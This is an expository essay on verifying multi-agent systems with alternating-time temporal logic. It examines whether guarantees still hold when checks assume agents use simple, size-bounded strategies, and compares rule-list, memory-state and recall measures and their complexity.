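# Do Safety Guarantees Hold When Verification Assumes That Agents Use Simple Strategies?

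## What is verified, and why strategies are restricted

The verification of multi-agent systems is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how a system can behave. In a multi-agent system, several agents, which may be people, programs, robots or institutions, influence what happens. Verification establishes what some of them can bring about even if the others work against them. For instance, the operator of a ticket machine needs to know that a customer can always get a ticket, which means that the customer has a strategy that works. An election authority needs to know that a voter and a briber cannot arrange a reliable sale of a vote, which means that they have no strategy for doing so.

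Some verification methods consider only simple strategies, meaning those that are short to write down, need little memory or run fast. Their guarantees assume that agents use only such strategies, so anyone who relies on them needs to know which agents this assumption covers and how safe it is to make.

### Models of interaction

The usual technique is model checking. An engineer describes the system as a finite model, writes the requirement as a formula of temporal logic (a logic for statements about how events unfold over time), and runs an algorithm that decides whether the formula is true of the model. Early model checkers treated closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state. Most systems of interest are open, meaning that their behaviour also depends on choices made outside them. Demanding that every possible run of an open system meet the requirement is often too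 strict, and demanding only that some run meet it is often too lax. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents a logic for stating an intermediate condition, that one part of the system can make its own choices so that the requirement holds however the rest of the system behaves.

Their models are concurrent game structures, which have finite sets of agents and states. In each state, every agent has at least one available action, and all agents choose at the same time. A transition function determines the next state from the current state and the actions chosen. A labelling lists the basic facts, or atomic propositions, that are true in each state.

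One of their examples, a railway crossing, has two agents, a train and a gate controller, and four states, here called *away*, *waiting*, *cleared* and *inside*. In *away*, the train can stay or request entry, which leads to *waiting*. There the controller can grant the request (the next state is *cleared*), deny it (back to *away*) or put off the decision (the state stays *waiting*). A cleared train can enter (*inside*) or give up its permission (back to *away*). Once the train is inside, the controller can keep the gate closed to others or reopen it to new requests (back to *away*). Only one agent has a choice in each state, so the model is turn-based. It fits the general definition because the other agent has a single available action.

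### Strategies and the ATL operator

An agent's strategy is a function that maps each history, a finite sequence of states up to the present, to an action available in the last state of that history. A coalition's strategy consists of one such function for each member. When coalition A follows strategy s from state q, many infinite paths are still possible because the other agents can take any available action at each step. The outcome set out(q, s) contains all of these paths.

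The logic ATL, alternating-time temporal logic, puts this set to use. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true in q when

there is a strategy s for A such that every path in out(q, s) satisfies γ.

The order of "there is" and "every" matters because the coalition commits to a strategy first, and that strategy must then succeed whatever the opponents do, including things no sensible opponent would do. The formula means that γ holds on every path of the model if A is empty, and on at least one path if A contains all the agents.

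The goal γ describes a path. The two most important operators are F ("eventually") and G ("always"). F p is true of a path if p holds now or at some later state, and G p is true if p holds now and at every later state. There are also X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). A goal of the form F p is a reachability goal, and a finite stretch of play can show that the coalition has achieved it. A goal of the form G p is a safety goal. A single bad state shows that it has failed, but no finite stretch of play can show that it will always hold.

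At the crossing, starting from *away*, the controller can keep the train out forever by denying every request, so ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside is true. The train cannot guarantee that it gets in, because the controller may postpone its decision forever, so ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F inside is false. Together, they can get the train inside. A controller that denies every request satisfies its safety requirement but is useless to a railway, so specifications usually pair a safety goal for one agent with a reachability goal for another.

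An ability claim is that one side has a strategy for achieving its goal, and an inability claim is that it has none. In turn-based models, if one side has no winning strategy, the other side has a strategy that stops it. This need not hold when agents move simultaneously. Alur and colleagues describe a state in which two agents each pick one of two actions, and p becomes true exactly when the picks match. The first agent has no strategy that makes p true in the next state, and the second has none that makes it false. So a proof that an intruder cannot force entry does not, in general, provide a method for keeping the intruder out.

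### Memory, information and the cost of an unrestricted check

An algorithm can easily decide whether a good strategy exists in basic ATL, even though there are infinitely many functions from histories to actions when strategies are unrestricted. The algorithm works with sets of states and uses one operation, which takes a set and finds all the states from which the coalition can force the next state to lie in that set.

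For a safety goal, the algorithm starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the coalition cannot keep the system within the set, until nothing changes. For example, if the controller's goal is to keep the train outside, the safe states are *away*, *waiting* and *cleared*. The algorithm removes *cleared* because the train can enter from there. From *waiting* the controller can deny the request and return the train to *away*, and from *away* the train can only stay or move to *waiting*. No more states are removed, so the formula is true in *away* and *waiting*. For a reachability goal, the algorithm starts with the goal states and adds those from which the coalition can force the system into the set. The total time is proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula.

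The calculation also yields a strategy for the controller, "in *waiting*, deny", which is memoryless because it depends only on the current state. A strategy with recall may use the whole history. For ATL goals in models where every agent sees the full state, a coalition that can win with recall can also win without it.

Recall does matter for richer goals. Suppose an agent in the middle of a corridor has to visit both ends, in either order. Under a memoryless strategy, the agent turns the same way every time it is in the middle, so it never reaches the other end. Goals of this kind belong to ATL*, an extension of ATL in which temporal operators combine freely. Checking ATL* without restricting strategies takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Researchers still work on this problem, and *ATL*AS* (2025) describes an automata-based tool for verifying abilities under strategies with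 full recall.

All this assumes perfect information, under which every agent can tell every state from every other. Under imperfect information, an agent cannot tell some states apart and must act the same way in them. *Natural Strategic Ability*, by Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, illustrates this with a small model adapted from earlier work on a robber and a bank. The robber enters the bank just as it sets a code to 0 or 1, and then has one try at the code. If the robber can see the code, he has a winning action in either case. If the two situations look the same to him, he must take the same action in both, and in one of them it sets off the alarm. Memory can now help even with a simple reachability goal. If the robber had watched the bank set the code and only afterwards lost sight of it, he could still succeed with a strategy that uses recall, but not with a memoryless one.

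*The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) lists the computational complexity of model checking ATL for each of the four combinations.

| Strategies | Perfect information | Imperfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | polynomial time (PTIME-complete) | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| With recall | polynomial time (PTIME-complete) | undecidable |

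A Δ₂ᴾ problem is one that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could also call on a solver for NP problems, such as the satisfiability of Boolean formulas. In practice, solving one may require an exponential-time search. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and every formula, however long it runs. In the polynomial cells, the time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number typically grows exponentially with the size of the system's description. For example, twenty independent yes-or-no variables give about a million states.

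Alur and colleagues announced the undecidability result on the basis of a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, and other researchers repeated it for years without a published proof. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They show how to turn any deterministic Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a concurrent game structure with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 have a joint strategy for avoiding an error state forever exactly when the machine, started on an empty tape, never halts.

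The third agent only chooses branches of play, which represent the cells of the machine's tape and the gaps between them. Agents 1 and 2 each observe a single, different proposition, so some neighbouring branches look identical to agent 1 and others look identical to agent 2. On the branch where the machine's head stands, agent 1 can avoid the error state only by naming the machine's next step. Agent 1 cannot tell this branch from the one beside it, so it names the same step there too. On that neighbouring branch, agent 2 must repeat the step to stay safe, and because it cannot tell that branch from the next one, it repeats the step there as well. This moves the head one cell to the right; for a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. The team can stay safe only by simulating the machine faithfully at every step, so an algorithm for checking the formula would decide whether Turing machines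 halt, which no algorithm can do.

The strategies in this proof are primitive recursive, so ordinary programs can compute them. Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to the agents' imperfect information. A mild restriction on strategies therefore does not help. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) proves that the problem stays undecidable for three or more agents when they may use any finite amount of memory. A fixed limit on the number of memory states makes the problem decidable, because a finite model then has only finitely many strategies to check. The complexity is Δ₂ᴾ, the same as for memoryless strategies.

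Verification can also be decidable without restricting strategies. Alur and colleagues proved that in turn-based models the check is decidable in exponential time if every coalition in the formula has just one member. The difficulty comes from teammates who see different things. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) recovers decidability for classes such as hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. An analyst can keep full recall for a system with this structure, but many systems lack it. For example, two guards watching different corridors can't be ordered this way, because each sees something the other doesn't.

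### Two reasons for counting only simple strategies

The first motive for restricting strategies is realism. An ATL formula such as ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩F ticket is true even if the simplest strategy that gets a ticket has millions of clauses, which would make the machine useless to real customers. Jamroga and colleagues observe that "humans are quite bad at executing complex plans" and unlikely to come up with them unaided. Their model of a ticket machine has eleven states, so a standard strategy is a table with eleven entries, one of which needlessly tells the customer to press "cancel". Three rules achieve the same goal: select a ticket if nothing has happened yet, pay after selecting, and otherwise wait. They call such an ordered list of condition-action rules a natural strategy. Their logic NatATL replaces ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k γ, which is true when A has a natural strategy for γ of size at most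 k.

They extend the argument from people to simple robots, sensors and the components of the Internet of Things. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) take it further in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* by adding a budget for actions to the limit on rules. In their example of delivery drones, a route can satisfy every rule and still fail because the manoeuvres drain the battery. According to Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, strategies with unbounded memory are often impossible to implement in practice.

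The other motive is feasibility. Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, called a logic for agents with a given memory a compromise, "rather realistic but with a reasonable complexity", and contrasted it with the undecidability of most models that combine perfect recall with imperfect information. Jamroga and colleagues also hoped that searching only simple strategies would make it possible to verify larger systems, though they offered theoretical complexity results and no measurements. The gain depends on the setting. When agents have perfect recall and imperfect information, limiting the size of strategies makes an undecidable problem decidable. Under perfect information, verifying ATL already takes little computation, and searching for a short strategy can take more than searching for one of any length.

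Analysts may restrict strategies for realism or for feasibility, and the two motives support different conclusions. Realism is a claim about the agents, which evidence about them can refute. Feasibility depends on the algorithm, however capable the agents are, so an analyst who limits strategies to make the check finish learns nothing from doing so about what an attacker can do.

This hardly matters for the ticket machine, because the limit applies to the customer, and Jamroga and colleagues stress that they do not assume the other agents follow natural strategies, or any strategy at all. It matters more for security requirements, many of which claim that an adversary is unable to do something. Jamroga and colleagues suggest that an election may be safe enough if the voter and the briber have no vote-selling strategy of size 50 or less, since most voters could neither follow a more complicated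 scheme nor trust the briber to keep to it. A briber could remove that obstacle by handing out a phone app that works through the instructions.

Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, raise the same difficulty for limits on computing time. They want a secure file system to keep an intruder from logging in as someone else "no matter how smart strategy he chooses to play", but accept that unconditional security may be unattainable, so designers often have to settle for protection against attackers with bounded computing power. Cryptographers usually consider only attacks that run in polynomial time, and Dima and Jamroga doubt that this limit will last, given the prospect of quantum computers. This leaves open which conclusions of a check still hold if the real opponent is more capable than was assumed.

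## Choosing a measure of simplicity

An analyst needs a scale to judge whether a real opponent is more capable than the assumed one, and the literature offers several. NatATL limits the length of the list of rules that makes up a strategy. Other logics limit the number of internal states of the machine that carries out the strategy, or the number of past states an agent can remember. These scales rank strategies differently, so an attacker that counts as simple on one may be far over the limit on another.

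### The size of a rule list

A memoryless natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. The condition is a Boolean formula over the model's atomic propositions, and the action must be available in every state where the rule could apply. At each step, the agent carries out the action of the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition is always ⊤, which is true in every state, so some rule always applies.

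Jamroga and colleagues propose three measures of size: the number of different propositions in the list, the length of its longest condition, and the total number of symbols in all its conditions, excluding parentheses. They use the total by default. It doesn't count actions, so an extra rule adds only the symbols in its condition.

Their ticket machine shows how much the wording matters. Written out in full, the customer's three rules are:

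1. if ¬ticket ∧ ¬selected ∧ ¬paid ∧ ¬error, select;
2. if selected, pay;
3. if ⊤, idle.

The first condition has four propositions, four negation signs and three conjunction signs, which makes eleven symbols. The other two have one each, so the size is 13. A second list also gets the ticket:

1. if paid, idle;
2. if ticket, idle;
3. if error, idle;
4. if selected, pay;
5. if ⊤, select.

The exceptions come first here. A customer who reaches the last rule is in none of the four labelled situations, so ⊤ can replace the long condition.

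| Measure | Three-rule list | Five-rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 3 | 5 |
| Different propositions | 4 | 4 |
| Longest condition | 11 | 1 |
| Total symbols | 13 | 5 |

The rules for *ticket* and *error* don't help the customer get a ticket, but the list must include them because a strategy has to give an available action in every state, and the customer cannot make a selection in those two. According to Jamroga and colleagues, no list of size 4 works, so ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩≤5 F ticket is true and ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩≤4 F ticket is false.

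A strategy that someone has written down therefore gives only an upper limit on the size required. That is enough to show that agents restricted to strategies of that size can achieve something, but not that agents restricted to smaller ones can't. Even if the obvious vote-selling scheme takes 60 symbols, a cleverer wording may fit into 50.

A coalition's total is the sum over its members, so they share the bound k and each uses up at least one symbol of it. *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) gives an example with two robots that serve the two output belts of a machine. Both start at the same belt, and a unit that arrives at an unattended belt falls and breaks. Robot 2 can see whether it is at the same belt as robot 1, but not which belt that is.

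Under imperfect information, conditions concern what the agent knows, so robot 2's rules use an operator K, for "robot 2 knows that". Robot 1 always stays. Robot 2 moves if, for all it knows, the system is still in its initial state, and otherwise it stays. This joint strategy has size 6. If robot 2's first rule is instead "if you know that this is not the initial state, stay", the list needs one fewer negation sign and the size drops to 5, the minimum. K counts as one symbol, however many states the agent must rule out to know something.

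### Rules about the past

Natural strategies with recall use regular expressions as conditions. A regular expression describes a set of sequences, using a dot for "followed by", a star for "repeated zero or more times", and a union sign for "or". A rule applies when the whole history of states matches its expression. The default measure for these strategies again counts symbols, but it ignores an opening ⊤*, which stands for any earlier history.

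Jamroga and colleagues illustrate this with a small model of robot soccer. The attacker runs towards the goal with the ball, and the goalkeeper either moves out or stays on its line. One step later, the attacker has to choose its shot. A lob beats a goalkeeper that moved out, and a straight shot beats one that stayed. The attacker can score with the following rules.

| Condition | Action | Symbols counted |
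|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | run | 1 |
| ⊤ · ⊤ | run | 3 |
| ⊤* · moved · ⊤ | lob | 3 |
| ⊤* · stayed · ⊤ | shoot | 3 |
| ⊤* | idle | 1 |

The first two rules cover histories of one and two states, and the next two depend on what the goalkeeper did one step ago. The size is 11.

No memoryless natural strategy of any size wins this game. The model puts the labels *moved* and *stayed* only on the states directly after the goalkeeper's decision. The two states in which the attacker chooses its shot have no labels, so any Boolean condition that is true in one is also true in the other. An ordinary memoryless strategy can assign different actions to these two states because it does not depend on labels. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) notes that each natural strategy translates into an ordinary one, "but not vice versa".

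### How the vocabulary changes the size

The soccer attacker fails without recall because of the modeller's labels, although neither the moves nor the rules of the game prevent it from winning. Labels can also have a less extreme effect, changing only the size of a strategy. In the 2019 work on imperfect information, a rover has to get through a maze full of hostile agents, and fog sometimes hides what is ahead. The model has no proposition for fog, so the rover's rules have to express it as "I do not know that there is a creature ahead, and I do not know that there is none", which takes eight symbols and appears in several rules. The whole strategy has size 101. Jamroga and colleagues then add a proposition *fog*, and a strategy for the same behaviour is about half that size. They report 51, but this leaves out the one symbol of the final rule, so it should be 52.

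Labels also affect whether an agent can combine short strategies. The robber of the previous section can open the safe from either of the two states inside the bank with a one-symbol strategy, "always try 0" in one state and "always try 1" in the other. He can also guarantee that he gets inside, but no list of any size wins from the entrance, because the two inside states have the same label and need different actions. In ATL with perfect information, if a coalition can force the game in one step into states from which it can win, it can also win from its current state. This inference fails in NatATL, even with no limit on the length of the combined strategy.

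Jamroga and colleagues define a class of models in which labels impose no such limits. A model is fully distinguishing if, for every set of states, some proposition is true in exactly that set. In these models, if a coalition can win with a natural strategy of size k that uses recall, it can also win with a memoryless natural strategy of size k.

One way to see this is to restrict each agent to the actions that its strategy with recall uses in each state. The coalition can still win, so by the standard result for ATL it can win without memory. Each agent can then write its memoryless strategy with one symbol per action, because a single proposition picks out exactly the states where the strategy uses that action. The original list had at least one rule for each of these actions, so the new list is no longer.

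The remedy requires many propositions and changes what the measure means. A fully distinguishing model with n states needs 2ⁿ propositions, which is 128 for the seven states of the soccer game and 2,048 for the eleven states of the ticket machine. In such a model, the soccer attacker can win without recall using a strategy of size 4, with one symbol each for running, lobbing, shooting and idling, and the ticket strategy shrinks from size 5 to 3. But a single symbol can stand for any set of states, however irregular, so a strategy's size no longer reflects how hard it is to recognise the situation.

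An analyst therefore has to choose the labels before choosing k, and the labeling mistake to avoid depends on the claim being checked. If the claim is that a user can do something, including a proposition that the user cannot perceive makes a difficult strategy look short. If the claim is that an attacker cannot do something, the model also needs labels for everything the attacker can observe. Without them, the check may report that no strategy exists at any size even though the attacker has a short one.

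### Counting memory states

The main alternative measures a strategy's simplicity by how many internal states a machine needs to carry it out. The machine is a finite-state transducer. At each step, it reads the current state of the game, outputs an action and moves to its next internal state. Vester calls a strategy a k-memory strategy if a transducer with k internal states can carry it out, so memoryless strategies are those with k = 1.

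Jamroga and colleagues prove that rule lists with recall and transducers can express the same strategies, provided that the transducer, like the rules, reads only a state's labels and not its identity. To turn a list into a transducer, they build an automaton for each rule that tracks whether the history fits the rule's pattern. The automata run in parallel, and the transducer outputs the action of the first rule in the list that fits. To turn a transducer into a list, they write a regular expression for the histories that lead to each internal state, add the current labels, and attach the action that the transducer outputs.

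The proviso about labels matters in the soccer game. A transducer that recognises the game's states needs only one internal state, but one that reads their labels needs three, because the attacker has to run, lob and shoot in different states that share the same empty label.

The two representations can express the same strategies, but their sizes can differ greatly. Suppose that an attacker acts exactly when a warning light was on 20 steps ago, and that the light can change at every step. The rule for this strategy is ⊤* followed by *light* and then twenty copies of ⊤, which together with a default rule comes to 42 symbols. A transducer has to store the last 20 values of the light, because each will determine a later action, so it needs a separate state for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations.

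Gaps of this kind are well known for regular expressions and automata, and *From Finite Automata to Regular Expressions and Back* (Gruber and Holzer, 2014) surveys them. For infinitely many n, there is an expression with n letters for which every equivalent deterministic automaton has at least (5/4)·2^(n/2) states. Jamroga and colleagues use such expressions as conditions in a model with one agent and two states, and conclude that rule lists can be exponentially shorter than any equivalent transducer. Their article corrects an error about this relationship in an earlier conference version, so citations of the result should refer to the later text.

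They suspect that some transducers are likewise exponentially smaller than any equivalent rule list, but have no proof. Gruber and Holzer show that every automaton with n states has an equivalent ordinary expression with at most 4ⁿ letters for each letter of the alphabet. Lower limits for ordinary expressions do not carry over directly to rule lists, because the order of the rules allows a list to express "everything except this pattern", which can make it much shorter.

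A strategy that needs no memory can still require a long list of rules. In a model with twenty yes-or-no variables, a table that prescribes one of two actions in each state needs only one memory state. But there are 2^(2²⁰) such tables, far more than the number of rule lists with up to 100,000 symbols, so almost all of the tables require lists longer than that.

A third scale measures how much of the recent past an agent can see. Vester contrasts earlier work, in which agents remember only the last m states of the play, with his own definition, in which agents choose what to store. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that this difference affects what an agent can achieve. In their example, the system passes through a blue or a red state, then stays in a neutral state for a random number of steps, and then the agent has to choose the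 colour that came up before. Two memory states are enough for this, but an agent that sees only the last m states fails for every m, because the neutral stretch may last longer than m steps.

These authors call their automaton-based strategies "bounded recall", but the name could equally describe the last-m-states definition, so readers can't tell from the term alone which limit applies. A finite automaton can run any strategy that depends only on the last m states, but it may need many more than m states of its own, as the warning light example shows.

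| Strategy | Symbols in a rule list | Memory states | Most recent states needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait k − 1 rounds, then act | 2k | k | k |
| Act if the light was on 20 steps ago | 42 | about 1,000,000 | 21 |
| Choose the colour that came up before | 5 | 2 | no fixed number is enough |
| Follow a typical table for 20 variables | over 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

With a limit of 50 on each scale, the warning-light attacker is simple by symbols and by recent states but far too complex by memory states. The attacker with the table is simple on both memory scales but far too complex by symbols. A proof that no attacker within one of these limits can succeed therefore leaves out many attackers within another. Converting a result from one measure to another is also difficult. Berthon and colleagues note that their methods would apply to natural strategies only after these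 were translated into automata, with an exponential increase in size.

### Costs of actions and degrees of truth

Most of these scales measure the strategy but ignore the cost of carrying it out. The only exception is HumanATL[F], the logic that Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) illustrate with delivery drones. Each action has a fixed cost, and the agent cannot refill its budget. The strategic operator has two limits, k on the size of the strategy and b on its total cost. If even waiting has a cost, as in their case study, any finite budget eventually runs out, so a safety goal with no end date requires at least one action with zero cost.

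Their logic also replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. The degree of an ability claim is the highest that any permitted strategy can guarantee. Someone still has to decide how high this degree must be for the claim to count as true. The paper's tool requires a degree of 1.

In one example, a carrier drone and its escort have to reach a rescue zone while keeping away from a pursuer, with k = 2 and a budget of b = 5. The strategy has two rules: both drones move right, and later both ascend. The first plan uses 6 units. Letting the escort hover during the last move reduces this to 5, but neither rule includes hovering. A tight budget can therefore force a plan to have more exceptions, which make its description longer, so an analyst can't set k and b independently.

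The example also measures k in rules, whereas the paper's definition counts symbols. By that definition, the first condition alone has size 3, because it joins two comparisons with "and". Such differences are common. Aruta and colleagues (2026) describe size as the number of symbols "or atomic propositions" in the conditions. For regular expressions, Gruber and Holzer find no general agreement on the proper measure. Common measures count all symbols including brackets, the nodes of the syntax tree, or only the letters. The smallest sizes under these measures for the same set of sequences differ by a factor of at most eight. That factor is negligible beside an exponential gap, but it can turn a bound of 50 into one of 400, so a published bound is hard to interpret without its counting rule.

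### What a symbol count says about people and machines

Jamroga and colleagues concede that the best representation is partly a matter of opinion. They defend theirs by pointing out that condition-action rules are standard in expert systems, planning and robotics, and that propositions summarise a huge state space in a few relevant concepts. As empirical support, they cite experiments on how people learn concepts, which found that the difficulty of learning a concept was often proportional to its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest propositional formula equivalent to it.

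These findings support counting the symbols within a condition, but they give less support to adding up those counts across an ordered list of rules. In the five-rule ticket strategy, the customer selects when none of the four labels applies. The shortest formula for this condition is probably ¬(ticket ∨ selected ∨ paid ∨ error), which has eight symbols, but the list expresses it with a single ⊤. People may find a default after a series of exceptions as easy as this count implies, but experiments on single concepts cannot establish that.

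Rules about the past are harder to measure by length. The warning-light strategy is shorter than the limit of 50 that Jamroga and colleagues suggest for vote selling, but hardly anyone could follow it without taking notes, because they would have to keep track of twenty changing values at all times. For human agents with recall, the number of memory states may be a better guide to difficulty. Even if difficulty were exactly proportional to length, we would know only that a strategy of size 50 is harder than one of size 20, not that voters will give up at 50.

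The experiments do not cover machines. A program can execute a list of a thousand symbols as reliably as a list of five, and Jamroga and colleagues accept that unrestricted strategies may suit a robot or program with extensive computing power.

The remaining difficulty is finding a strategy, and machines can help with that too. Aruta and colleagues used a language model, running on a single graphics card, to propose rule lists, which a model checker then accepted or rejected. Their largest configuration allowed a coalition of 11 agents a total of 100 symbols, or about nine each. They report this bound but not the size of the strategies found, so the result is not evidence that the model can devise a 100-symbol plan. Still, it means a designer cannot assume that an attacker will have to work out the plan unaided.

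A limit on memory states can rule out strategies that even devices with little storage could follow, because a device with b bits of storage can have 2ᵇ internal states. The warning-light strategy uses a million memory states but needs only 20 bits, which even a very cheap sensor has. A check that allows an attacker 100 memory states is certain to cover only devices with six bits of storage or fewer. Neither measure limits running time, and neither suits a neural network, which can have millions of parameters and still respond in milliseconds.

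## Running the check and what it costs

Once an analyst has chosen the labels, the measure and the bound k, an algorithm has to decide whether a strategy within that bound exists. For memoryless natural strategies, Jamroga and colleagues first give the most direct method, trying every candidate in turn.

### Listing, pruning and checking

The algorithm decides a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k γ as follows:

1. List every collective strategy of coalition A whose total size is at most k.
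2. Take one of them and delete from the model every transition in which a member of A departs from it.
3. Check whether every remaining path from the initial state satisfies γ. If so, answer "true". Otherwise restore the model and take the next candidate, and answer "false" when none is left.

After the deletion, all remaining branching comes from the opponents' choices, so the strategy works exactly if γ holds on every path. A standard algorithm for computation tree logic (CTL), a logic for statements about all or some paths of a graph, checks this in time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of γ.

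For the five-rule ticket strategy, the deletion leaves only ticket selections in the unlabelled states and only payments in the *selected* states. Everywhere else the customer waits. The check for F ticket then works backwards, starting with a set that contains only the state labelled *ticket* and adding a state once all its remaining transitions lead into the set. It adds the two *paid* states, where the machine prints the ticket, then the states from which paying leads there, and eventually the initial state. The candidate "always idle" fails because the customer never selects anything.

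If one ability claim contains another, the algorithm evaluates the inner one first, marks the states where it is true with a new proposition, and then evaluates the outer one.

### How many candidates there are

Each single check is fast, so the cost depends on the number of candidates. Jamroga and colleagues bound it by treating a condition as a string of at most k symbols, each of them a proposition or a connective. That allows roughly (|Prop|+|Bool|)^k conditions, and each can go with any of |Act| actions. A list has at most k rules, because every rule uses at least one symbol. The number of lists is therefore at most of the order of

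((|Prop|+|Bool|)^k · |Act|)^k = (|Prop|+|Bool|)^(k²) · |Act|^k.

The ticket customer has four propositions, three connectives ("not", "and", "or") and four actions. For k = 5 this gives 7²⁵ · 4⁵, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ candidates. A computer checking a billion per second would need over 40 million years.

The true number is far smaller, because the formula gives each of the five rules five symbols when the whole list has only five to share, and it counts strings such as "∧ ∧ paid" that are not conditions. Counting only well-formed lists that end in ⊤ gives 352,516, which a laptop can work through. But each additional symbol multiplies this count by about 17.5, so even with this small vocabulary there are some 580 billion lists at k = 10 and more than 10⁶⁰ at k = 50, the bound suggested for vote selling.

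Many of these lists prescribe the same behaviour. A memoryless natural strategy can react only to labels, and the ticket machine has five combinations of them: no label, *selected*, *paid*, *ticket* and *error*. The customer therefore has at most 4⁵ = 1,024 different behaviours. If an analyst tries them all and none succeeds, no memoryless natural strategy of any size can succeed. This shortcut helps only when there are few combinations, because with twenty independent propositions the behaviours vastly outnumber the short lists.

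### Strategies with recall

Deleting transitions no longer works for strategies with recall, because the right action in a state depends on how the play got there. Jamroga and colleagues instead follow configurations, each made up of the model's current state and, for each rule, the current state of a deterministic automaton that recognises the rule's regular expression.

An expression with k symbols has an equivalent nondeterministic automaton with at most 2k states, and making that automaton deterministic gives at most 2^(2k) states. If there are at most k rules, their automata have at most (2^(2k))^k = 2^(2k²) joint states, so there are at most |St| · 2^(2k²) configurations. When a play returns to an earlier configuration, the opponents have the same options as before, so checking simple reachability and safety goals only requires examining the first |St| · 2^(2k²) steps of each path.

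This proves that the check always ends, but it gives little indication of how long a check takes. The soccer attacker's strategy has size 11 and the game has seven states, so the bound exceeds 10⁷³ steps, although three moves decide the game. The bound is loose partly because it again assumes that every rule can use all k symbols. Dividing the symbols among the rules makes the exponent grow in proportion to k instead of k².

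An algorithm can guess each of these long paths step by step, storing only the current configuration and a counter, so the memory it needs is polynomial in k and the size of the model.

### The complexity results

Jamroga and colleagues measure the complexity of the check in two ways. If the bound k is fixed, they treat it as a constant, and only the model and the formula grow. If k is variable, its value adds to the size of the input, so a bound of 1,000 counts as a thousand symbols rather than four digits. Their results for perfect information are as follows.

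| Problem | Memoryless | With recall |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, no limit on size | PTIME-complete | PTIME-complete |
| NatATL, fixed k | polynomial time | in Δ₂ᴾ |
| NatATL, variable k, one ability claim | NP-complete | in PSPACE |
| NatATL, variable k | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | in PSPACE |

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Entries that begin with "in" are only upper limits. The Δ₂ᴾ entry for recall looks improvable because, with k fixed, the number of configurations is a constant multiple of |St|, so a checker could build the configuration graph and run the ordinary CTL check on it in polynomial time. For variable k with recall, the article's closing summary mentions Δ₃ᴾ, in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, but its theorem and table both give PSPACE, which is the result to cite.

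With memoryless strategies and variable k, checking a single ability claim is in NP because an algorithm can guess a list and then check it quickly. Jamroga and colleagues show that the problem is also NP-hard by turning satisfiability into a game. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a Boolean formula true. In the game, a refuter picks a clause of the formula, then a verifier picks a variable in that clause and declares it true or false. The verifier wins if the declaration makes the clause true.

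The article's example is (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃). The verifier can reach x₃ from either clause. To satisfy both clauses through x₃, it would have to declare x₃ true after the first and false after the second. But the two states carry the same label, so a rule list makes the same declaration in both. A winning list therefore gives a consistent assignment, and such a list exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The list needs one symbol for each clause, one for each variable and one for the default rule, though the article's count omits the last.

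If the formula is unsatisfiable, no rule list wins this game, however long it is. An ordinary memoryless strategy would still win, because it could treat the two x₃ states differently. The hardness in this proof therefore comes from the shared labels, which act like imperfect information, and not from the limit on length.

### Where the restriction saves work

The table shows that assuming simple strategies doesn't make an ability claim easier to check under perfect information in a model that lists its states one by one. If the bound on strategy size is variable, the problem goes from polynomial time to NP-complete or harder. In practice, tools for NatATL use plain ATL as a quick first test.

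The restriction makes other questions easier to decide. For memoryless strategies, it lowers the worst-case complexity of deciding whether an agent wins in an equilibrium (a stable outcome) from doubly exponential time to a level between NP and PSPACE. It also helps under imperfect information, where Jamroga and colleagues found that almost all the complexity results for natural strategies carry over from perfect information. With recall, restricting agents to natural strategies makes an undecidable problem decidable. The restriction helps less with memoryless strategies, because the unrestricted check is already in Δ₂ᴾ. Aruta, Improta and colleagues have since developed a tool for natural strategies under imperfect information, with goals in linear temporal logic, and tried it on a gossip protocol, in which the parts of a distributed system pass information to one another.

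Adding chance to the model does not make the check much harder, as long as the coalition does not randomise. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) defines NatPATL, in which an action leads to several next states with given probabilities and an ability claim includes a probability threshold. For example, one formula expresses the claim that a voter has a strategy of size at most k that lets her find out, with probability at least 0.9, whether the signature on her vote is valid. The limit k applies to each member of a coalition separately, whereas in NatATL the members share it.

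If the coalition uses deterministic strategies, with or without recall, the paper reports that the check is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, correcting an earlier version that gave NP-completeness. If the coalition may randomise, the paper's upper bound rises to EXPSPACE (exponential memory), because the unknown probabilities become real-valued variables in an arithmetic formula.

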